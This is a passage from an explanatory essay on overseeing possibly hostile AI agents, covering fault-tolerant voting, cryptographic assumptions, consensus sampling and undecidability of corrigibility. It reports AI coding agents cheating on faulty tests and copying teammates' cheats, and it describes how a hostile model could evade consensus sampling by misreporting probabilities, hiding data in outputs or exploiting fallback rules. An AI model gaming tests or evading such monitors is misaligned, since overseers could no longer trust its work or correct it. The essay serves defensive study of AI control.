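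$$s_i = c + m\,i \pmod p ,$$

where $c$ is the code. The shares are points on a line. A single share reveals nothing about $c$, since for every possible code exactly one slope fits, while any two shares determine the line.

The true line can also be recovered if one of the four machines reports a false share. It passes through the other three shares, while a wrong line can pass through at most two, the false share and one honest one. With only three machines, the true line and a wrong one could each pass through two shares, and nobody could tell them apart. For larger $f$, the line becomes a polynomial of degree $f$. The true polynomial matches at least $n-f$ shares and a wrong one at most $2f$, so recovery is certain if $n > 3f$.

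Secure computation also lets machines calculate with shared values. The gates could check a day's payments against the cap without any single gate learning the amounts. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson proved in 1988 that machines can compute any function this way if fewer than a third are corrupted, even when the adversary has unlimited computing power. The security is perfect, meaning the result is never wrong and nothing leaks except what the output reveals. In 1989 Rabin and Ben-Or raised the limit to fewer than half, but their method has a tiny chance of error and needs a broadcast channel, on which everyone is certain to receive the same message.

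They did this without signatures, by using tags that only one checker can verify. In simplified form, a machine holds a share $s$ and a tag $t = ks+b \pmod p$, while the checker keeps the random numbers $k$ and $b$ secret. To pass off a false share $s'$, the machine needs a tag $t'$ with

$$t'-t = k(s'-s) \pmod p ,$$

so it has to guess $k$. Its own share and tag are compatible with every value of $k$, which leaves a chance of $1/p$ however long it computes. If $p$ has eighteen digits, the chance is below one in $10^{17}$.

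Pfitzmann and Waidner later showed that similar tags can even replace signatures in agreement protocols with any number of corrupted parties. The parties have to prepare the tags while they still have a reliable broadcast channel, and each preparation covers a limited number of messages. So an overseer can tolerate many corrupted parts against an unbounded agent if it finishes the setup before the agent can interfere.

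| Task | Tolerated faults | Main assumptions | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on one sender's order, no signatures | $f < n/3$ | Known limit on delays; receivers know who sent each message | Lamport and colleagues |
| The same task with signatures | Any $f$ | Known limit on delays; the adversary cannot forge signatures | Lamport, Shostak and Pease; Dolev and Strong |
| Agreement under partial synchrony, with or without signatures | $f < n/3$ | Delays eventually settle (needed only for progress) | Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer |
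| Secure computation, perfect security | $f < n/3$ | Known limit on delays; private channels | Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson |
| Secure computation, tiny error | $f < n/2$ | Known limit on delays; private channels; broadcast | Rabin and Ben-Or |

Among these results, only those that use signatures require a limit on the adversary's computing power. In practice, results that use private channels may need one too. Machines on the internet usually create a private channel by encrypting their messages, and an unbounded agent could break most such encryption. To get the private channels that the theorem assumes, the overseer needs cables that the agent can't reach, or secret keys as long as the messages, as in Shannon's perfect secrecy.

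### Missing information and missing time

A scheme has information-theoretic security if the adversary lacks the information it would need to win. Splitting the code into shares is an example, because a single share is equally consistent with all million possible codes. A scheme has computational security if the adversary has enough information but would take too long to use it. Public-key signatures can only be computationally secure, because an agent with unlimited computing power can forge them by trial and error.

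Nobody has proved that forging takes long, either. Such a proof would settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Cryptographers trust a scheme because many capable people have tried and failed to break it. In 2026 AI systems began trying too, so that year's results are a fair test of how firm the assumption that forging takes long is.

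### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on $n$ true-or-false variables, where each condition involves at most three variables, and the task is to decide whether some assignment satisfies every condition. Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps. ETH is the conjecture that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case.

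OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026. Anthropic's paper, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$. The algorithm also counts the solutions, and the proof has a machine-checked version. According to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), a simpler refutation followed within about a month.

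The refutation of ETH removes the support for every result of the form "if ETH holds, this problem is hard", but it doesn't show that P equals NP. As Beame (2024) explains in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, ETH was a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, and a running time such as $2^{n/\log n}$ refutes ETH while still growing faster than any polynomial.

OpenAI's algorithm doesn't give anyone a faster attack on a real key either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the algorithm differs from plain exhaustive search only for inputs with at least $2^{131071}$ variables or clauses, far more than the roughly $2^{266}$ atoms in the observable universe.

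Deployed signature schemes rely on the hardness of particular problems, such as factoring large numbers (for RSA) or the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves, rather than on ETH itself. Subexponential factoring algorithms have existed for decades, but the best general attack on well-chosen elliptic curves took exponential time. In late October, researchers in Bochum posted a subexponential algorithm for that problem too, as kjfriedo reported in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*.

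Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, extended the technique to some lattice problems, which are the basis of several newer schemes. The derivation, which Smart wrote with ChatGPT, describes the input sizes at which the method would start to help as "astronomical". The elliptic-curve attack draws on the same method, so it probably has the same limitation. These results don't threaten today's keys, but they weaken the reasons to expect longer keys to always be exponentially harder to break.

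### Cheaper attacks on real keys

The results on 1024-bit RSA are more practical, though narrower. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents, working with cryptographers, found easier ways to forge 1024-bit signatures and factor keys of that size. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, so the attacks matter only to systems that still use 1024-bit keys.

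Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that one forgery takes about four billion queries and that the agents reduced the computation required by a factor of 3.5. If the queries have to go to the device that holds the key, as is common in attacks of this type, the overseer can defend itself by counting them. A director who signs twenty payments a day would need more than 500,000 years to answer them all, while an automated signer that answers a thousand requests a second would need about 46 days.

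Factoring needs no such cooperation. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes how Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt existing software, then factored an 896-bit RSA number in ten days in September 2026. The work would have taken a single graphics processor about 30 years, so finishing in ten days took the equivalent of roughly 1,100 processors running at once, which many companies could rent.

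A signature scheme can also lose strength before anyone deploys it. In July, an attack found with AI roughly halved the bits of security of HAWK, a candidate for a future standard, as *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains. If a scheme is designed to take $2^{128}$ steps to break, halving the bits reduces that to $2^{64}$ steps. Larger keys could restore the lost security but would make the scheme somewhat less efficient.

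### Weaknesses that nobody has published

The most worrying evidence for an overseer is a joint announcement in December by Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI that their unreleased models had led researchers to weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms or publish the methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards, newer schemes designed to resist quantum computers. Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and the centre said it concerned algorithms in current use (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

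The US National Security Agency told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to move to the post-quantum standards faster. In its guidance, the agency lists methods to remove, including some that websites and software publishers widely use, but doesn't say that anyone has broken them. It suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't move yet, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

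The replacements also rest on conjectures. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, examined a new quantum attack on the family of lattices used in several of the standards. The attack is harmless at present, because even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions. But the group expects the attack to improve, and recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and making each one easy to replace.

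The two companies say the undisclosed weaknesses have always existed, so any guarantee that relied on the affected schemes was never as strong as its users believed. A hostile agent that found such a weakness would have no reason to report it. An overseer who relies on signatures is assuming that the monitored agent hasn't privately found the kind of weakness that similar models have already found in testing.

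None of the 2026 results affects the $3f+1$ bound, quorum overlap or secret sharing, because their proofs assume no limit on the adversary's computation. Adding a fourth machine on protected cables therefore protects the decision to stop an agent better than using a longer signing key. The overseer still has to justify its choice of $f$, because if all four machines run the same software, a flaw that lets the agent into one lets it into the rest.

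## Do fault thresholds work for groups of AI models?

So far every part of the overseer's system has run a simple program. The company may want AI models to do oversight jobs that need judgement or writing, such as checking an invoice for fraud or drafting a script that pays suppliers. Nobody can certify that a particular model is safe, but the company could buy models from several developers and rely on most of them being safe, just as the four-machine protocol works whichever single machine is corrupted. This requires a way to combine the models' outputs that a hostile minority can't exploit, and models that don't all fail together.

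### Voting on decisions and voting on text

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose running $3f+1$ AI modules on the same input and settling the result with a Byzantine consensus protocol. This suits choices from a short list, and they suggest reducing outputs to a common set of commands. In one of their examples, five modules in a self-driving car judge an object on the road. Four take it for a plastic bag and one takes it for a person, so the car drives on. A majority seems the wrong rule here, since a needless stop usually costs far less than hitting someone. They do discuss lower voting thresholds, which have the drawback that a single faulty module may be able to stop the car at will.

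Voting doesn't work for open-ended text because honest models rarely write exactly the same thing. Suppose three honest models each write a payment script in which 100 lines can each be phrased in two equally good ways. If the models choose at random, any two of them will produce the same script about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. The overseer could compare what the scripts do instead of how they are worded, but a hostile model can hide a security flaw or a secret message in the details, and inspection won't reliably find it.

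### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) compares the probabilities that models assign to a text, instead of comparing the texts they write. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a text gives the probability that the model would have written that text, even if another model wrote it. A script is suspect if only one model was at all likely to write it.

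Let $p_i(y)$ be the probability that model $i$ gives to output $y$. There are $k$ models, and the overseer assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and have it write a candidate $y$.
2. Compute all $k$ probabilities of $y$. Let $g(y)$ be the average of the $s$ smallest and $f(y)$ the average of all $k$.
3. Release $y$ with probability $g(y)/f(y)$. Otherwise, return to step 1.
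4. After $R$ rounds without a release, abstain.

Suppose $k=3$ and $s=2$. If the three models give a short, ordinary script probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, then $g = 0.025$ and $f = 0.03$, so the algorithm releases it with probability 5/6. If a hostile model writes a script with a backdoor and gives it a probability of 0.3, while the other two each give it one in a billion, the chance of release is about one in a hundred million.

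### Deriving the three bounds

In any one round that takes place, the probability that the algorithm both draws $y$ and releases it is

$$f(y)\cdot\frac{g(y)}{f(y)} = g(y) .$$

Since $g(y)$ averages the $s$ smallest probabilities, it can't exceed the average over the $s$ safe models. Let $U$ be the set of unsafe outputs, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average probability that a safe model produces something in $U$. Adding up $g(y)$ over $U$ shows that one round releases an unsafe output with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so over $R$ rounds

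$$\Pr[\text{unsafe output}] \le R\,\varepsilon .$$

The algorithm never uses $U$, so nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance, and the bound holds for every possible definition. It also holds whatever probabilities the other $k-s$ models assign, however much computation went into choosing them, so in that respect the guarantee does not depend on how capable those models are.

A hostile model might also try to send a secret through the outputs. To bound how much it can send, Kalai and colleagues describe a different procedure that produces exactly the same results. The safe models alone write $R$ candidates. The procedure then goes through them in order and releases $y$ with probability $g(y)$ divided by the safe models' average probability for $y$, so the chance of drawing and releasing $y$ is again $g(y)$. The hostile models can affect only which candidate is released, if any, so they have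 at most $R+1$ options and can send at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits.

The algorithm releases something in a given round with probability $Z$, the sum of $g(y)$ over all outputs, so it abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$. To keep $Z$ from being tiny, the safe models must overlap. Their overlap is

$$\Delta = \sum_y \min_{i \text{ safe}} p_i(y) ,$$

which is 1 if they all have identical probabilities and 0 if no output is possible for all of them. Suppose more than half the models are safe. Then the $s$ models with the smallest probabilities for $y$ must include a safe one, so the largest of those $s$ probabilities is at least the safe models' minimum. The average $g(y)$ is therefore at least that minimum divided by $s$. Summing over all outputs gives

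$$Z \ge \frac{\Delta}{s}, \qquad \Pr[\text{abstain}] \le \left(1-\frac{\Delta}{s}\right)^{R} .$$

Suppose that two of three models are safe, with an overlap of 0.2 and an average risk of one in a million. The chance of abstaining is then at most $0.9^R$, and the bounds for different values of $R$ are:

| Rounds $R$ | Risk at most | Abstention at most | Leakage at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 1 bit |
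| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 35% | 3.5 bits |
| 50 | 5 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 5.7 bits |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.003% | 6.7 bits |

A hostile model can push abstention up to this bound by assigning zero probability to everything the safe models might write. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other method can lower the worst-case risk without abstaining more often.

### A test with hidden card numbers

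Kalai and colleagues tried the algorithm on images, with 30 prompts such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two of the three sources were ordinary runs of an image model. The third used the same model but invisibly encoded a made-up 20-digit card number in each image. A decoder recovered the full number from all 150 of these images.

Picking a source at random would release a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling released none in 30 attempts at each $R$ from 1 to 4, but with so few attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0 to 12 per cent. The abstention rate fell from 37 per cent at $R=1$ (interval 20 to 56) to 23 per cent at $R=2$ (10 to 42), 10 per cent at $R=3$ (2 to 27) and 0 per cent at $R=4$ (0 to 12).

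The two ordinary sources overlapped completely because they were the same model. The bound therefore allows abstention rates of 50, 25, 12.5 and 6 per cent, and the measurements are consistent with those limits. The hostile source was also easy to detect, since it put all its probability on a single image that the other sources would almost never produce. Kalai and colleagues therefore call the experiment a sanity check.

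### What the bounds take for granted

The overseer must know each model's true probabilities. If a hostile model writes a script with a backdoor and reports the same tiny probability for it as the safe models do, the ratio $g(y)/f(y)$ becomes 1 and the algorithm releases the script. The overseer therefore has to run the models itself, or trust whoever does. For models that reason at length before answering, the true probability of an answer is usually impractical to compute, because it is a sum over all the chains of reasoning that could lead to that answer.

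Too little overlap between safe models is a harder problem. If one safe model always uses British spelling and another always uses American, they have no overlap on any text that contains the word "colour", and the algorithm always abstains. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may have very little overlap on long texts. One of their suggestions is to have a small trusted model write the output with short hints from larger ones. Short, tightly specified outputs also help, so the method suits the gate's payment requests much better than a letter to a supplier.

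The bounds apply to one prompt at a time, so the risk adds up over many prompts. A company that makes 20 requests a day for ten years makes 73,000 requests, and at $R=10$ the bound on the total risk is 73 per cent. Leakage adds up too. A 20-digit card number takes about 67 bits, so at 3.5 bits per response a hostile model that knows the number needs at least 20 responses to reveal it in full.

Finally, $s$ of the models must actually be safe. If every model gives an unsafe answer to some prompt, consensus sampling will too. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than $k-s$ models, whereas some jailbreaks already work on many models.

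### Removing abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant called Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always gives an answer. If $R$ rounds pass without a release, it makes a shortlist of the rejected candidates that came closest to acceptance. It then scores each by adding up the $k-s$ largest probabilities that any models gave it, and releases the one with the highest score. The risk bound becomes

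$$R\,\varepsilon + (1-Z)^R \rho ,$$

where $\rho$ is the probability that this last step releases something unsafe.

The paper treats the extra term as negligible, which is correct only if $Z$ isn't tiny. In the example with an overlap of 0.2 and $R=10$, up to 35 per cent of prompts reach the last step. When the safe models barely overlap, nearly all prompts do. A hostile model can then put all its probability on one unsafe output, which gives that output a very high score, so the model only has to get it onto the shortlist. Better engineering can't remove this weakness entirely, because Kalai and colleagues prove that any method that never abstains must, for some choice of safe models and unsafe outputs, multiply the safe models' average risk by at least $1/Z$. For $Z = 0.1$ that is a factor of ten, and for long texts it could be extremely large.

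In simulations with a minority of hostile models, Reliable Consensus Sampling took 83 per cent of its answers from safe models. Ordinary consensus sampling abstained 72 per cent of the time and gave an answer from a safe model 20 per cent of the time. But hostile models also supplied the answer more often with the new method, in about 17 per cent of runs compared with 8 per cent, although *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* presents the results as a large gain in safety. When the hostile models colluded, the figures were 32 and 16 per cent. An answer from a hostile model may still be harmless. The new method is better if abstaining does as much harm as a bad answer. For a payment gate, where refusing is usually safe, ordinary consensus sampling is the better choice.

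### Do independent versions fail independently?

Voting and consensus sampling need most of the models to stay safe when some fail. In the 1980s, engineers had to ask whether the same condition held for N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program and the system takes a vote. Swedish State Railways ran two versions of its signalling software and turned the lights red whenever they disagreed.

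Knight and Leveson tested the idea in the mid-1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the project with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. In a million random tests, 23 of the versions succeeded more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, when independent failures would have produced about 126, and on two tests eight versions failed at once. Several programmers had made the same subtle mistakes. For example, more than one overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line.

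Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A follow-up by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to reduce shared faults.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) have since repeated the exercise with AI systems in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the same specification to coding agents built on 23 models and tested the 48 programs that passed an initial screening. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The paper traces many of these failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still helped a great deal. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group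 of three failed 131 times, and about two-thirds of all possible groups never failed.

So redundancy can be well worth having even when failures are correlated. But the tests were random, and a hostile agent would search for inputs on which the versions fail together. The overseer can't rule out such inputs by testing more. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low.

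### How many votes is a panel worth?

Language models that judge other models' work share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A standard formula converts the average correlation $\phi$ between the errors of $k$ judges into an effective number of independent votes:

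$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi} .$$

With $k=9$ judges and a correlation of $\phi = 0.39$, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above $1/\phi$, or about 2.6.

A fault threshold depends on how often a whole group of models fails together, which can't be worked out from the correlations between pairs. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems (5.2 per cent), more than twice the rate that the correlations between pairs predicted. Voting, or any other way of choosing among these models' answers, can't get those problems right.

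A majority can also outvote the models that are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was correct on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the majority was correct on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model was correct on 90.5 per cent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

The obvious remedy is to choose models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much this helps when two models check the same claims. If each accepts a share $p$ of false claims, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then both accept a false claim with probability

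$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p) .$$

For $p = 0.2$, this is 4 per cent with no correlation, 9.8 per cent with $\rho = 0.36$ and 8.2 per cent with $\rho = 0.26$. A moderate drop in correlation therefore makes little difference unless the models also become more accurate. In measurements of judgements read from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of joint acceptance fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading the activity, the rate rose slightly.

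Models with different brand names may also have a common origin. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has disclosed a link between them. The study also found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. If that trend continues, the models in a group will become less independent of each other as they become more capable, which is the opposite of what an overseer needs.

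All these studies measured unintentional mistakes. They don't show how often several models would turn hostile together, and nobody has a good estimate of that. But models that learn from similar data by similar methods could plausibly acquire the same bad aims too, so an overseer shouldn't treat them as independent without a specific reason.

### Why copies count as one fault

Copies of one model are the extreme case because they share their flaws, as machines running the same software do. In a group of four copies, realistically either none or all of them will be corrupted. deVadoss and Artzt accept that a flaw shared by more than $f$ modules breaks the guarantee, and they recommend using modules with different designs.

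The overseer should therefore count origins as well as votes. Suppose ten models vote, and the protocol tolerates three corrupted ones. If four are copies of model A, three are copies of B and three are copies of C, the system can tolerate a flaw in B or C but not one in A. Changing the number of copies of each model doesn't help, because when ten votes come from three origins, at least one origin has four or more. The company needs a fourth model with a separate origin, for the same reason that a group of three machines can't tolerate one corrupted one.

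Consensus sampling makes this choice harder because models with similar training tend to overlap more, which reduces abstention, but are also more likely to share a flaw. The image experiment had perfect overlap because its two safe sources were the same model, and a flaw in that model would have left no safe source. An overseer wants models that give similar answers when they are safe and fail in different ways, but no one yet has a reliable way to build such a set.

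### Failures that spread

Fault thresholds also assume that a message from a corrupted party does not by itself corrupt an honest one. This can be false for AI agents that read each other's work.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Agents had instructions to report such a problem and not to write code aimed at the test. Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated. When agents could see a teammate's cheat that the system had labelled as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

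Catching the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them also cheated. Vaid also placed a single permanent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of ordinary agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. The rate was 44 per cent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent among the rest. A threshold of $f=1$ would have been correct at the start but far too low soon afterward.

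The effect varies a lot between models. About 80 per cent of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the agents may have copied it partly because it was the only working method they had seen. On a second problem, none of the agents in the large networks cheated. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one team experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat.

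An overseer can block much of this spread by limiting what the models see of each other. Models that vote on payments can exchange signed votes of "pay" or "refuse" without explanations, and each can read the invoice separately. Consensus sampling doesn't require the models to read each other's work as instructions or examples, but it gives them all the same prompt. If that prompt includes a shared record containing an accepted cheat, every model may become more likely to produce that cheat, and the algorithm will then be more likely to release it because they agree.

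## What can no overseer decide about an arbitrary agent?

An overseer who can't find several independent models might prefer to inspect one agent thoroughly before connecting it to anything. But no program can read an agent's code and determine correctly, for every agent, whether it will ever cause a specified bad event. Unlike the FLP theorem, which limits how separate machines coordinate, this result limits analysis, so even a single overseer with the agent's complete code and unlimited computing speed can't always get an answer.

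### A thief that waits for a program to finish

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves this for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction and shutdown. Let $B$ be some behaviour that violates it. An agent $A$ and an environment $E$ (everything the agent interacts with, also written as a program) belong to the set EVERBAD if the agent has any chance of ever doing $B$:

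$$\text{EVERBAD} = \{\langle A, E\rangle : \Pr[A \text{ in } E \text{ ever triggers } B] > 0\}.$$

The proof works for any bad event that an agent can trigger, so let $B$ be a request for £1 million. Suppose an inspector $V$ always finishes and always reports correctly whether a pair is in EVERBAD. Take any program $P$ and build an agent $A_P$ that does the following:

1. Run $P$, and send no requests while it runs.
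2. If $P$ finishes, request £1 million.

In an environment that does nothing, $A_P$ misbehaves if and only if $P$ finishes, so $V$ could be used to determine whether any given program finishes. That is the halting problem, and Turing proved in the 1930s that no program solves it.

Turing's argument also applies directly to agents. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that contains a copy of the inspector and runs it on the agent's own code. The agent misbehaves if the answer is "safe" and behaves well forever if the answer is "unsafe", so the inspector is wrong either way.

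The difficulty comes from the range of programs that the inspector has to judge, and it arises even when the agent is simple. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A simple agent could check these numbers in turn and steal at the first exception. An inspector that correctly judged whether this agent would ever steal would settle the conjecture.

Real computers have finite memory. A machine with $M$ bits of memory has at most $2^M$ states, so if it runs without outside input for more than $2^M$ steps, it must be repeating itself, and an inspector could in principle wait until then. But with one kilobyte of memory that could take $2^{8192}$ steps, and Melo and colleagues point out that the inspector would need a much larger computer than the one it inspects. Large neural networks can be hard to check even if they take only one number as input. *Recursive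 querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (2026) proves that it is NP-hard (at least as hard as 3-SAT) to decide whether a network without loops, with one input and one output, ever gives an output other than zero.

### Rice's theorem and the containment of superintelligence

In 1953 Rice showed that the same problem affects nearly every question about what programs do. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem states that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no program can decide whether each possible program has it.

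The proof works like the waiting thief example. Suppose that a program which runs forever without any output lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead.) Let $G$ be a program that has the property. For any program $P$, we can write a new program that runs $P$, discards the result and then behaves like $G$. The new program has the property exactly when $P$ finishes. In Nayebi's proof, $G$ is the request for £1 million.

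The theorem doesn't cover the structure of the code (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*). For example, an inspector can count a program's states or check whether an agent's code contains an instruction to open a network connection, but can't always tell whether the agent would ever reach that instruction.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied the halting argument to an AI far more intelligent than any human. They describe a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then harms people if the computation finishes. It follows that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether running that program on that input will harm anyone. To extend this result to a superintelligent machine, they assume the machine can run any program and takes the state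 of the world as its input.

The conclusion depends on a demanding definition of containment. A machine is containable only if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act in all other cases. A gate that sometimes refuses a harmless action fails this test, even if it never allows a harmful one. The paper's title is therefore too broad, since the proof establishes only that no overseer can block all harmful programs and also allow all harmless ones.

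They accept that approximate solutions are possible, but say that the overseer would at best have a small, positive error rate. That is true of errors overall, but the errors can all be safe ones. A checker that accepts only agents it has proved harmless will reject some good agents but never accept a bad one.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, points out that the core argument goes back to Rice, and that engineers need to understand particular programs rather than arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, for example, is easy to predict. This is the right reading of the theorem, which rules out a single method that works for every agent but doesn't rule out a proof about the agent the company wants to use. CSER also suggests that engineers could build an advanced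 AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, but this would be hard to do for the many agents whose job includes writing and running code.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses these results to argue that there can be no general guarantee of alignment for AI systems in open-ended use. Großmann acknowledges that the results cover the worst case, so a restricted system may still be easy to verify.

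### What if the overseer had an oracle?

With an oracle for the halting problem, an overseer could get past the theorem and decide EVERBAD for ordinary agents. An oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers every question of some fixed kind in one step, even if no program can answer them all. The overseer would write a program that tries all possible runs of the agent, of length 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, and stops if it finds the bad event. It would then ask the oracle whether this program ever stops.

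Nayebi's extension, the oversight-oracle barrier, also gives the agents access to the oracle. Post proved that no program with access to an oracle can solve the halting problem for all programs with access to the same oracle. The waiting thief argument still works, except that $P$ may now consult the oracle while it runs. So a stronger oracle doesn't help an overseer if the agents can use it too, but it might help if only the overseer can use it.

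In Nayebi's application, the oracle represents the transcripts of an oversight protocol, such as a debate between two AIs. But Nayebi finds that for basic debate and several similar protocols, an ordinary program that always finishes can check any transcript. The oracle in those cases answers only questions an ordinary program could answer, so it adds no power and the barrier is the original theorem.

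Nayebi also places EVERBAD in the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies problems by how many alternating "there is" and "for every" conditions they need. A problem is in $\Sigma_1$ if the answer is "yes" exactly when a mechanical check succeeds for some number $t$. It is in $\Pi_1$ if the answer is "yes" exactly when the check succeeds for every $t$. If the check can use an oracle from level $\Sigma_k$, these classes become $\Sigma_{k+1}$ and $\Pi_{k+1}$.

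According to the paper, EVERBAD with such an oracle is in $\Pi_{k+1}$. This appears to be a mistake, because the formula in the paper's proof describes the pairs outside EVERBAD:

$$\langle A,E\rangle \notin \text{EVERBAD} \iff \forall t : \text{no possible run of length } t \text{ triggers } B .$$

A pair is in EVERBAD if there is a $t$ for which some possible run of length $t$ triggers $B$, which puts the set in $\Sigma_{k+1}$. The level given in the paper can't be correct in general, because without an oracle ($k=0$) it would put EVERBAD in both $\Sigma_1$ and $\Pi_1$. Every problem in both classes is decidable, so this would contradict Nayebi's own theorem.

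The proof of undecidability doesn't depend on the level, but the correction matters to an overseer. Because EVERBAD is in $\Sigma_1$ for ordinary agents, a search that runs long enough will find a violation if one is possible. But a search that has found nothing so far doesn't prove that the agent is safe, however long it has run, because a violation could still turn up later.

### Checking a limited number of steps

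The question is undecidable because "ever" puts no limit on the number of steps. If the overseer asks only about the next $H$ steps, and the agent has only finitely many possible observations at each step, the overseer can try every possible run. This may still take far too long, since two possible observations per step give $2^{1000}$ runs over 1,000 steps.

Nayebi makes the stronger claim that a randomised program can decide whether the probability of the bad event within $H$ steps is exactly zero, in polynomial time and with only a small chance of error for any agent. The proposed test simulates the agent many times, adds random noise to the results for privacy, and reports "safe" if the estimated rate of bad runs is below one quarter. This works for agents that either always misbehave within $H$ steps or never do. But an agent that steals in one run out of ten would pass almost every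 time if the test uses enough runs to estimate the rate accurately.

A stricter test could reject any agent that misbehaves even once. An agent that misbehaves in a share $p$ of runs still passes $n$ independent runs with probability $(1-p)^n$. To exclude a rate of $p$ with 95 per cent confidence, the overseer needs this probability to be at most 0.05, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p} .$$

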